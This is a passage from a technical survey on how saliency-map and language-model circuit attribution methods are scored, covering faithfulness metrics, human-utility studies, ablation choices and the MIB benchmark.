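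Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity don't let users infer how the model responds to a change. Sarpong and Commey describe the result more broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both properties.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a separate limit. When features are collinear, meaning that they carry largely the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of features in order) at once. Suppose two features are nearly identical, and retraining produces some models that rely on one and some that rely on the other. A ranking that is faithful to each model must change between them, so it isn't stable. A ranking that never changes is wrong about some of the models, and one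 that leaves the features tied is incomplete. This is a particular problem for ROAR, because it relies on retrained models.

### Which conflicts each explanation covers

The three explanations are compatible, and the function $g$ above can illustrate all of them. At $x = 1$, a complete method gives a score of 1, while the gradient gives −2. When infidelity is computed by removing the whole feature ($I = 1$), the score of 1 has an error of 0 and the gradient has an error of 9. With a small change ($I = 0.1$), the score of 1 has an error of 0.09 and the gradient has an error of 0. The size of the change therefore determines which method has the lower infidelity.

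The conflict arises because nobody specified which change the score should predict. If the user cares about small changes, the right score is −2, and a complete method can't return it with this baseline. Measurement error could also contribute. If $g$ were a network trained without inputs near 0, its output there might be unreliable, which would make the test with $I = 1$ unreliable too.

The conflicts from earlier tests can be sorted in the same way:

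| Conflict | Most likely explanation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Random words beat real attribution methods | Measurement error | The advantage disappears when all methods keep the same share of words |
| ROAR gives far better scores to random blocks than to random pixels | Measurement error | Neither control contains information about the model |
| Deletion and insertion prefer different rankings of redundant features | Underspecified concept | The scores conflict even when they are exact |
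| On a linear model, filling with zeros favors gradient times input and adding noise favors the gradient | Underspecified concept | Each fill tests a different correct attribution |
| A feature has a positive SHAP score, but increasing it lowers the output | Limit on attribution | Completeness determines the score without regard to the local slope |
| No single ranking starts with both the most damaging feature and the most damaging pair | Limit on attribution | The most damaging feature may not belong to the most damaging pair |

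Fill values are difficult to classify as either a source of error or part of the claim. Replacing a gray patch with a more realistic one can reduce error, but the fill also determines what the input is being compared with. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of reference can be either. It therefore makes sense to search for the best fill only after deciding what comparison the map is supposed to explain.

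The large comparisons can't show how much of the overall disagreement each explanation accounts for. In LATEC, the settings varied along with the claims the metrics tested. DocXEval held the settings fixed, but several of the metrics that agreed there test similar claims.

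## Whether higher scores brought better or more useful methods

New attribution methods usually come with better scores. *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (2024) reports that its method scored best on MuFidelity, another name for faithfulness correlation, in all settings but one, and markedly improved insertion scores. After years of such reports, the published scores should show steady progress. Experiments with people are needed to tell whether any progress mattered to those who look at the maps.

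### Comparing scores over time

Published scores can't simply be compared across years, because the same method gets very different scores in different papers. Petsiuk and colleagues scored Grad-CAM on VGG16 and ImageNet in 2018. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) and Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), later did the same.

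| Grad-CAM on VGG16 | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Petsiuk and colleagues | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Poppi and colleagues | 0.111 | 0.196 |
| Fel | 0.073 | 0.232 |

The deletion scores are fairly close, but the highest insertion score is three times the lowest. Fel used a random fill and only 100 images. Poppi and colleagues don't say what image their insertion test starts from. A black starting image would lower the score, but probably not enough to explain the gap. In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024), Grad-CAM averaged 0.694 on insertion from a black image and 0.786 from a blurred one.

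Differences of this size can hide a real improvement or make it look like a decline. In 2026, Møller and colleagues introduced a method called Ra-NEM and compared it with RISE on ResNet50. Ra-NEM's insertion score was 0.607 higher than its deletion score, while the difference for RISE was only 0.568. But Petsiuk and colleagues had obtained a difference of 0.619 for RISE in 2018, which makes Ra-NEM seem slightly worse. Møller and colleagues used the same fills as Petsiuk and colleagues, but they took the network from a different software library and tested 1,000 images instead of the whole validation set.

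Methods can be compared fairly only within the same experiment. Møller and colleagues ran nine methods on four networks and subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score, so a higher result is better. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network from 2022, and ViT is a transformer that classifies images.

| Method | Year | ResNet50 | VGG16 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2013 | 0.396 | 0.296 | 0.158 | 0.325 |
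| Integrated Gradients | 2017 | 0.397 | 0.313 | 0.332 | 0.456 |
| Grad-SHAP | 2017 | 0.389 | 0.310 | 0.311 | 0.362 |
| RISE | 2018 | 0.568 | 0.532 | 0.253 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 2018 | 0.484 | 0.502 | 0.321 | 0.254 |
| Smooth Pixel Mask | 2019 | 0.436 | 0.474 | 0.251 | 0.384 |
| IBA | 2020 | 0.531 | 0.522 | 0.311 | – |
| NEMt | 2025 | 0.505 | 0.304 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Ra-NEM | 2026 | 0.607 | 0.395 | 0.468 | 0.506 |

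On VGG16, none of the later methods beats RISE, and Ra-NEM comes fifth. On ResNet50, only Ra-NEM beats RISE, by 0.039, while five training runs of Ra-NEM differed by up to 0.021. Progress is clearer on the newer networks, where Ra-NEM beats the best pre-2025 method by 0.136 on ConvNeXt and by 0.050 on ViT. Møller and colleagues suggest that RISE's smooth maps suit the two older networks but not networks that process an image in patches. They also acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair to Smooth Pixel Mask and NEMt, which search for a small sufficient set of pixels without ranking the rest.

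### Training a method on the metric

Ra-NEM's training target is the score itself. Møller and colleagues know of no earlier method that optimizes the deletion or insertion curve directly. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network to produce the maps:

1. The second network reads the classifier's internal activations for an image and gives every pixel a score.
2. The procedure picks a random number $k$ and keeps the $k$ highest-scored pixels.
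3. It replaces the other pixels with black, blur or noise, chosen at random.
4. The classifier processes the result, and training adjusts the second network to raise the probability of the class the classifier originally predicted.

This works because the insertion score is an average over all values of $k$. If $p(k)$ is the class probability when only the top $k$ of $d$ pixels remain, then

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{ins}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} p(k) = \mathbb{E}_k\big[p(k)\big],$$

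so raising $p(k)$ for random $k$ raises the score. Choosing the top $k$ pixels is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient. Møller and colleagues therefore add random noise to the pixel scores and use a smooth approximation of the choice when they compute the gradient. Training takes 12 to 16 minutes per classifier. After that, Ra-NEM takes an average of 0.004 seconds to produce a map, compared with 12.8 seconds for RISE.

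Ra-NEM also did well on metrics other than the one it was built to optimize. Its maps changed the least, on average, when slight noise was added to the images. On ResNet50, blacking out the top-ranked 16.8% of the pixels was enough to change the predicted class, compared with 24.2% for RISE and 31.3% for Integrated Gradients. This second result is hardly independent evidence, because the metric Ra-NEM optimized was also based on removing pixels, and Ra-NEM had seen the black fill in training.

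Møller and colleagues also report that Ra-NEM passes the randomization test, with an average rank correlation of 0.051 between maps from the trained and randomized classifiers. This doesn't justify their conclusion that Ra-NEM has learned to do more than outline the object. Its second network takes the classifier's activations as input, so randomizing the classifier scrambles that input. A network trained only to outline dogs from the same activations would probably pass too.

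They thought the ranking of methods was stable because Ra-NEM came first on ConvNeXt whether the fill was noise, black or blur. The order below first place was less stable. RISE beat Integrated Gradients with each of those fills, but lost to it when they used black for deletion and blur for insertion, the combination used in the table.

### High scores for empty maps

A better score means little if a map can achieve it without any information about the model. Poppi and colleagues demonstrated this for two metrics that researchers often use on relatives of Grad-CAM. Both metrics multiply the image by the map, which darkens the low-scored pixels, and compare the model's confidence before and after. If the confidence is $y$ on the full image and $o$ on the darkened one, Average Drop is the average of

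$$\frac{\max(0,\; y-o)}{y}\cdot 100$$

over many images, and lower is better. Average Increase is the percentage of images for which $o$ is greater than $y$, and higher is better.

Poppi and colleagues then built a deliberately useless map, Fake-CAM. It gives every pixel a score of 1 except the top-left pixel, which gets 0. Multiplying an image by this map barely changes it, so the model's confidence hardly drops.

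| Method, on VGG16 | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 |
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 |

Fake-CAM had the best Average Drop on all six networks in the study and the best Average Increase on four of them. Its Average Increase is close to 50, probably because blackening one corner pixel nudges the network's confidence up about as often as down.

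The deletion score distinguishes Fake-CAM from the real methods. On VGG16, Fake-CAM scored 0.329, nearly three times the worst score of any real method. The insertion score was less reliable. Fake-CAM got 0.357 on VGG16, which beat three of the five real methods, including Grad-CAM. Nearly all of Fake-CAM's pixels are tied, so the software's tie-breaking probably determined the order in which they were restored.

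To exclude such maps, Poppi and colleagues proposed a combined metric, ADCC:

$$\mathrm{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{average drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

Coherency measures how similar the map is to one recomputed on the darkened image, and complexity measures how much of the image the map highlights. All three quantities run from 0 to 1. Fake-CAM highlights nearly the whole image, so its ADCC is almost zero.

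In 2026, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* showed that another uninformative map, HalfCAM, can score well on ADCC. HalfCAM gives every pixel a score of 0.5, except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Its complexity is about 0.5, and its coherency is 1 because the map never changes. If halving the image's brightness didn't reduce the model's confidence, HalfCAM's ADCC would be $3/(1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75$. The real methods that Poppi and colleagues tested on ResNets scored between 0.70 and 0.79.

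The same paper proposes a replacement, ARCC, which uses ROAD in place of Average Drop and gives HalfCAM a low score. On the paper's own images of geometric shapes, ARCC agreed better with the correct maps than any other metric did, possibly because it gives higher scores to compact maps and some of the shapes are very small. On FunnyBirds it was no better than ROAD alone. Average Drop agreed least with the correct answers on both datasets, but it is still widely used five years after Fake-CAM.

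### Whether the maps help people

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether studying saliency maps helps people predict what a model will do. They recruited 1,150 participants online and gave them one of three tasks:

- *Detecting a bias.* A network distinguished huskies from wolves mainly by the background, such as snow.
- *Learning an expert strategy.* A network separated two plant families by their leaves, whose shapes don't give the answer away.
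- *Understanding failures.* An ImageNet network often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images. While studying, some participants saw maps from one attribution method, some saw no maps, and a control group saw maps of whatever stands out visually, made without the model. Nobody saw maps during the test, because a map could give away the prediction without explaining it. In the husky and fox tasks, half of the model's predictions were wrong, so recognizing the animals did not help participants predict its output.

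The usefulness of a method after $K$ training images is the accuracy of people who saw its maps divided by the accuracy of people who saw none:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's prediction, and $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ are the predictions of participants who trained with and without maps, respectively. The overall utility score combines the three rounds, and a score above 1 means the maps helped.

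| Maps | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly on the husky task. In the first round, Grad-CAM raised accuracy from 55.7% to 77.6%. On the leaf task, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly. No method helped on the fox task.

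Newer methods weren't consistently more useful, and the task mattered more than a method's age. The gradient and Occlusion both date from 2013, yet Occlusion came second on the husky task and the gradient tied for first on the leaf task. Colin and colleagues suggest that coarse maps suit a network that relies on a broad background, while fine maps suit one that relies on the veins or edges of a leaf.

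They then compared utility with the deletion score and found a weak, possibly negative relation. Some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful. Insertion and MuFidelity scores were no better at predicting utility. But with only six methods per task, a rank correlation has to reach almost 0.9 to be statistically significant, so the study can't rule out a moderate positive relation. Pooling the tasks doesn't solve this, because each task used a different network and deletion scores aren't comparable across networks.

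Fel's thesis, which appeared online in 2025, presents the same experiments, including the checks on insertion and MuFidelity, so it isn't a replication. One section uses deletion, insertion and MuFidelity scores to support a new attribution method, EVA. On CIFAR-10, EVA's MuFidelity is 0.352, more than twice that of the next-best method. The next section reports that deletion scores predict usefulness poorly, and an appendix reports the same for insertion and MuFidelity. Fel concludes that attribution maps are enough to find biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones.

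Colin and colleagues propose that the maps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image a network uses but not what it detects in them. If a map highlights the ears of both species, the participant still doesn't know which property of the ears matters. Consistent with this, the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike for the foxes than for the huskies and wolves. The leaves fit this explanation less well. Integrated Gradients helped participants on the leaves, even though the regions it highlighted for the two classes were more alike than those most methods highlighted on the foxes.

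*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested people on a more practical task, judging whether a classifier's label was right. The 320 lay users saw each image with the label and the classifier's confidence. A third of the images were adversarial examples. On ImageNet, users were right 72.4% of the time without a map, 72.6% with Grad-CAM, and 76.1% with three similar training images instead of a map. On dog breeds, they were right 61.7% of the time without a map, 60.6% with Grad-CAM, and 56.7% with Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the most important region of a fixed size.

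Heatmaps did seem to help on unaltered ImageNet images. Nguyen and colleagues estimated that the classifier alone, with its label accepted whenever its confidence was high enough, would be right 80.8% of the time. Users who saw only the confidence would reach 84.8%, and users who also saw a heatmap would reach up to 88.8%. But one of the heatmaps that beat the classifier alone by 6 to 8 points came from an object detector with no access to the classifier. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from drawing attention to the object rather than explaining the decision.

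Nguyen and colleagues also found that users' accuracy correlated poorly with the pointing game and with two other measures of how well a map matches a box around the object. This isn't very surprising, since a map can highlight a bird accurately without helping anyone decide whether it is a lorikeet.

Neither study shows that the metrics fail to measure faithfulness, since a faithful map can be too complicated to use. Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a system that highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong, which would be useful without being faithful. But usefulness was part of the original motivation. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced RISE with the example of a network that mistook a black sheep for a cow, and hoped that maps would help people fix such mistakes. If a better deletion score doesn't predict that a map will help people more, developers who want useful maps need to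 test whether people benefit from them.

### Why gains were slow to accumulate

The most visible obstacle to measuring progress is the lack of a shared protocol. Grad-CAM's insertion scores on VGG16 differ between papers by more than the gap between the best and worst methods in most single studies, so nobody can add up the gains that successive papers report. A standard fill would make scores comparable, but it would also favor some methods over others, as Picard and colleagues showed for linear models. The ranking would still depend on the network. For the eight methods that Møller and colleagues tested on all four networks, the rank correlation between VGG16 and ViT is −0.17 under the same protocol.

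Researchers also tend to introduce a method and a metric together. The pointing game came with Excitation Backprop, the deletion and insertion scores with RISE, and Average Drop with Grad-CAM++. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* introduces both ARCC and a new method, RefineCAM, which performs best in the paper's own evaluation. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* proposes a metric and treats only that metric's ranking as reliable. Someone who thinks the existing metrics are wrong has a good reason to propose another and to design a method around the same idea of what matters, so this practice isn't necessarily self-serving.

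A method can score well because the metric repeats the method's own computation. In Fel's comparison, the Greedy-AS method had the best score on a robustness metric for all three datasets, but the worst insertion score on ImageNet. Fel points out that the method and the robustness metric use the same algorithm to search for adversarial changes. Sarpong and Commey describe an even closer match, a metric that checks whether a map's scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Methods that satisfy the completeness axiom, such as Integrated Gradients, pass automatically.

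Scores can rise even when we learn nothing new about the model. Blurring a map usually improves its ROAR score, and Fake-CAM does well on Average Drop without using any information about the model. Møller and colleagues found that filtering fine-grained noise out of gradients raised the score of Integrated Gradients from 0.374 to 0.407. The filtered map may well be more accurate, but we can't tell from the score whether it improved because the map describes the network better or because it has a shape that scores well on the test.

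This last problem seems the most serious, because a metric that rewards smoothness would still reward it even if researchers agreed on a protocol and independent groups ran the tests.

Progress was steadier in image classification, where years of competition on the same test images produced real improvements. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images by following the original procedures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models ranked in largely the same order as on the original images.

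The comparison with attribution needs care, because Recht and colleagues changed the images but kept the same measure of success. When Klein and colleagues changed the images in LATEC, the average ranking of attribution methods was fairly stable too. Changing the metric does reorder the methods, including ROAR's winners. One of those winners, VarGrad, had a worse deletion score than the plain gradient in Fel's ImageNet test (0.098 against 0.057) but a better insertion score (0.201 against 0.126). Image classification largely avoids this problem because people can label the images, and nearly everyone accepts agreement with those labels as the goal.

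### The case that progress did accumulate

Some of the progress came from identifying unreliable methods and metrics. The randomization tests gave researchers a specific reason to distrust Guided Backprop and influenced later work. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, mention that Grad-CAM had passed such a test when explaining why they chose it for their experiment. Fake-CAM gave researchers an easy way to check any new metric. Benchmark scores don't measure this kind of progress, and the continued use of Average Drop shows that researchers have been slow to act on such findings.

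Shared software has also made comparisons easier. Captum provides attribution methods, and Quantus provides ways of evaluating them, including the randomization test that Møller and colleagues ran. Researchers no longer need to rebuild every older method from its description, which removes one source of error. They still have to choose the fill, the patch size and the network, so two groups can run the same code and report incompatible scores.

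The best evidence that methods improved on the metrics probably comes from those for transformers. RISE and Grad-CAM++ do well on older convolutional networks but poorly on ViT, where Ra-NEM now leads. LRP Attention, which works only on transformers, came first on three of the faithfulness metrics in LATEC. Researchers have also put attribution methods to use beyond heatmaps, adapting them to find circuits in language models.

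Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) take a much more negative view in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They see a pattern of interpretability techniques, including saliency maps, causing excitement and then failing closer tests. Their other examples include pictures of what activates a single neuron, a months-long study of one circuit in a large language model, and sparse autoencoders. They describe the returns from more than a decade of interpretability research as "roughly nonexistent" and recommend putting fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability. They prefer representation engineering, which studies and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons. Hendrycks has worked on that approach, so he has a stake in the recommendation.

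Their conclusion about saliency maps is stronger than their evidence supports. They cite a finding that maps barely changed when researchers randomized a model's layers, but this was true of only some methods. The husky experiment also contradicts "nonexistent", since Grad-CAM clearly helped people predict a biased model's behavior.

Their stronger argument is that a short explanation leaves out the unusual cases. A model needs much of its complexity for cases that no simple rule covers, and those are often the ones in which it is dangerous. The results of Colin and colleagues fit this concern. The maps helped participants when a single broad cue, the background, explained most of the model's decisions, but not when they had to work out why an accurate network confused two similar kinds of fox.

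## Scoring circuits inside language models

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a network's behavior by its internal computations. Much of it looks for circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that supposedly carry out one behavior each. In a language model, the components are usually attention heads, which move information between words, and MLPs, which process the information at each word. Nobody has the correct circuit for an ordinary trained language model, or the correct saliency map for an image classifier. Researchers therefore score circuits much as they scored maps, by disabling parts of the model and measuring the effect on its output.

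### From a ranked list to a score

A common test case is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave an apple to", a model should continue with "Mary". Researchers pair each prompt with a similar one that has a different answer, such as "John". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, turned the usual procedure into a standard one:

1. Run the model on the paired prompt and store each component's output, called its activation.
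2. Give every connection in the model an importance score, and rank the connections.
3. Run the model on the original prompt. Leave the top-ranked share $k$ of the connections alone, and make all the others carry the stored activations from the paired prompt.
4. Record the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and average it over many prompts.

The faithfulness of the circuit $C$ is then

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

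Here $m(C)$ is the average logit difference when only the circuit's connections keep their original activations, $m(N)$ is the difference for the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the difference when every connection carries the paired activation. If $m(N) = 3$, $m(\varnothing) = -3$ and $m(C) = 2.4$, the circuit recovers 5.4 of the 6 points between $m(\varnothing)$ and $m(N)$, so its faithfulness is 0.9.

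Repeating this for increasing values of $k$ gives an insertion curve, with connections in place of pixels. Redundancy causes the same difficulty here as it does with input features. If two attention heads do the same job, disabling either one alone changes little, so a ranking based on individual effects may put both near the bottom.

The main difference is what replaces the removed part. A gray patch may be unlike anything in the model's training data, whereas the model does produce the activations taken from a paired prompt, which is why Mueller and colleagues prefer them. Later layers still receive a mixture of activations from two prompts, so this probably reduces distribution shift without eliminating it. The paired prompt also determines what the circuit has to explain. Both IOI prompts call for a name, so the replacement preserves the information that the next word should be a name,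 and the circuit only has to account for which name it is.

Circuit scores are also averages over a set of prompts, while a saliency map usually explains a single output. Faithfulness can exceed 1, because omitting components that push the output away from "Mary" can make the circuit's output favor "Mary" more strongly than the full model's does.

### Six choices behind one percentage

Before a standard procedure existed, each group used its own. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) identifies six choices that define an ablation, which means disabling part of a model. The right-hand column shows what Kevin Wang and colleagues chose in 2023 when they tested the IOI circuit they had found in GPT-2, a small language model.

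| Choice | Options | Original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, attention heads, neurons or learned features | Heads |
| Type of component | Nodes, edges (single connections) or whole paths | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, a mean, or the activation from another prompt | Mean |
| Word positions | All positions, or only those the circuit specifies | Specified positions |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or repair a corrupted one | Damage |
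| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside |

Miller and colleagues compared seven published works and found that no two had made the same six methodological choices. They then retested the IOI circuit, which had originally recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores. Replacing activations with those from another prompt instead of a mean lowered the scores, though for edges the difference was not statistically significant. Ablating at every word position also lowered the score. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, which ablated edges at specified positions, had a median score well over 100%.

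The score also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 89%, but dividing first gives 138%, because the second prompt scores 200%. Dividing first also gave substantially higher scores on the real circuit. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

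Two other published circuits were similarly sensitive. One recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Ablating the whole model with mean activations reduces accuracy to chance, about 33%. Ablating it with activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport reduces accuracy to 0%, because those activations supply a wrong answer.

An experiment with a known answer suggests that not all of this is measurement error. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so they knew exactly how it worked. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero breaks the program, but replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing. The connection therefore belongs to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under replacement. Earlier researchers had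 tested three automatic search methods, all of which use replacement, and the methods appeared to make mistakes because they were scored against the zero-ablation circuit. When scored against the replacement circuit, all three matched it perfectly.

This resembles the dispute over fill values for saliency maps, where the correct attribution can depend on the fill. Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit can be optimal only with respect to a set of prompts, an ablation and a metric together. They recommend testing a circuit in the form its authors describe and reporting the procedure precisely.

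Later papers have checked more of these choices but still differ in the ones they make. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments and repeats them with mean ablation, noting that zero is an arbitrary value for a model's activations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) replaces activations with those from other inputs and compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size. Every circuit beat all 100. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) relies on mean ablation and reports that its circuits did much worse on causal scrubbing, a stricter test that also checks the explanation of what each part does.

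Scores still depend on the prompts, too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looked for IOI circuits in GPT-2 using prompts with the two names in one order, then tested them on the other order. Circuits with 5% of the edges scored 0.12 to 0.20 on one order and −0.25 to −0.12 on the other, whichever order the researchers had used to find them. Miller and colleagues had also found the higher-scoring order easier.

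### The case for a shared benchmark

Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers can't tell from ad hoc tests whether a new method improves on an old one. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) fixes the models, tasks and paired prompts, and keeps a test set private so that researchers can't tune their methods to it.

In the circuit localization track, one of MIB's two tracks, methods rank the connections of four language models: GPT-2 (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and school science questions. Mueller and colleagues included the last two because hardly anyone had studied them at this level, so existing methods are less likely to suit them already.

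They noticed that researchers used "faithfulness" for two goals: finding the components that help a model reach the right answer, and finding every component that affects the answer, including those that hurt. They therefore defined two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

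Higher CPR and lower CMD are better. MIB measures $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and joins the points with straight lines. Half of the horizontal axis lies between the last two sizes, 50% and 100%, so small circuits have little effect on either score. A ranking that recovers nothing until every edge is included still has a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, and random rankings score about the same. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) proposes summaries that give small circuits more weight.

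The causal variable track tests whether a method can find a particular quantity inside the model, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. The method selects a location where the model might store the carry. The test then replaces the activation there with the one from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the location is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of these replacements that have the predicted effect.

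### Saliency methods applied to components

The exact way to measure an edge's importance is to replace its activation and run the model again. A large model has billions of edges, so this is impractical. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects with one backward pass:

$$I_{ij} = (a_i - \tilde a_i)\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial h_j}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of component $i$ on the original prompt, $\tilde a_i$ is its activation on the paired prompt, $h_j$ is the input to a later component $j$, and $z$ is the output. This is gradient times input, applied to an edge instead of a pixel, with the paired prompt as the baseline.

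EAP also has the saturation problem that led to Integrated Gradients. EAP-IG applies the same remedy, averaging the gradient at several steps between the paired prompt and the original. MIB uses five steps. The EAP-IG-inputs version takes the steps between the two prompts' input representations, while EAP-IG-activations takes them between the internal activations and needs more computation.

### What MIB found

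The table shows CMD for three task-model combinations. The last column gives the probability that a method ranks a random edge inside the circuit above a random edge outside it, measured on a fifth model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known IOI circuit. UGS learns a mask that disables as many edges as possible while preserving the model's output. Information flow routes (IFR) looks for components whose outputs resemble the inputs of later ones, without intervening on the model.

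| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| IFR | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

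Attribution methods and mask optimization did best, and EAP-IG-inputs had the highest average performance on both CMD and CPR across all the combinations. Exact patching did badly on Qwen, even though EAP is only an approximation of it. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow. They also note that it measures each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of disabling many edges together.

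EAP-IG-inputs, the overall winner, ranked the known circuit's edges slightly worse than plain EAP did, and no better than IFR, which has a poor CMD in the other columns. A result from one small model isn't conclusive, but this model is the only place in the circuit track where anyone can check the answer directly.

The main surprise on the causal variable track was that features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than individual neurons when MIB selected both with the same procedure. SAEs are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set, and researchers hoped that these features would correspond to concepts better than neurons do. For the position of the right answer in Llama's multiple-choice questions, SAE features averaged 58% and neurons 66%. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions in the activations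 specifically for the variable, reached 77%. No method did well at finding the carried 1.

The comparison covers only variables researchers had already thought of, whereas people often use SAEs to discover concepts they hadn't. But a different kind of test also favors neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit that makes Llama's verbs agree with their subjects, and found that about 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores. When the attribution method used to rank components was Integrated Gradients, circuits of SAE features were still somewhat smaller than circuits of neurons. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to another method, RelP, so the earlier advantage of SAEs came partly from the ranking method.

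### Have the scores accumulated?

MIB has a better claim to cumulative progress than the saliency benchmarks, because separate groups report results on the same models, tasks and ablations. In a 2025 shared task, three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report notable gains in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, particularly from combining several methods and from discarding edges whose effect changes sign when the training examples are resampled.

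However, the baseline scores in their tables are MIB's published scores on its public test set, while the new entries ran on the private set. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, give private-set scores for EAP-IG-inputs too, which allows a fairer comparison. Their entry, Hybrid-ens, averages the edge scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a mask-learning method. The edge-filtering entry is by Nikankin and colleagues. Each cell shows CPR first and CMD second.

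| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.73 / 0.01 | 1.15 / 0.05 |
| Hybrid-ens | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
| Edge filtering | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |

Hybrid-ens improves CPR in all three columns, but its average CMD is the same as the baseline's, 0.03. Edge filtering doesn't beat the baseline on either score in these columns, although Arad and colleagues single it out for its CMD. The entry also covered larger models, but there is no matching private-set baseline for them here.

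GIM made a larger gain in CPR. Edin, Christensen and colleagues designed it to handle redundancy within attention heads (*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, 2025). A head divides a fixed amount of attention among the words. If two words carry the same information and get half the attention each, suppressing one shifts its share to the other, and the output stays the same. The gradient is then close to zero for both words, although together they determine the output. GIM computes the gradient as if attention were spread more evenly, which approximates the effect of suppressing both.

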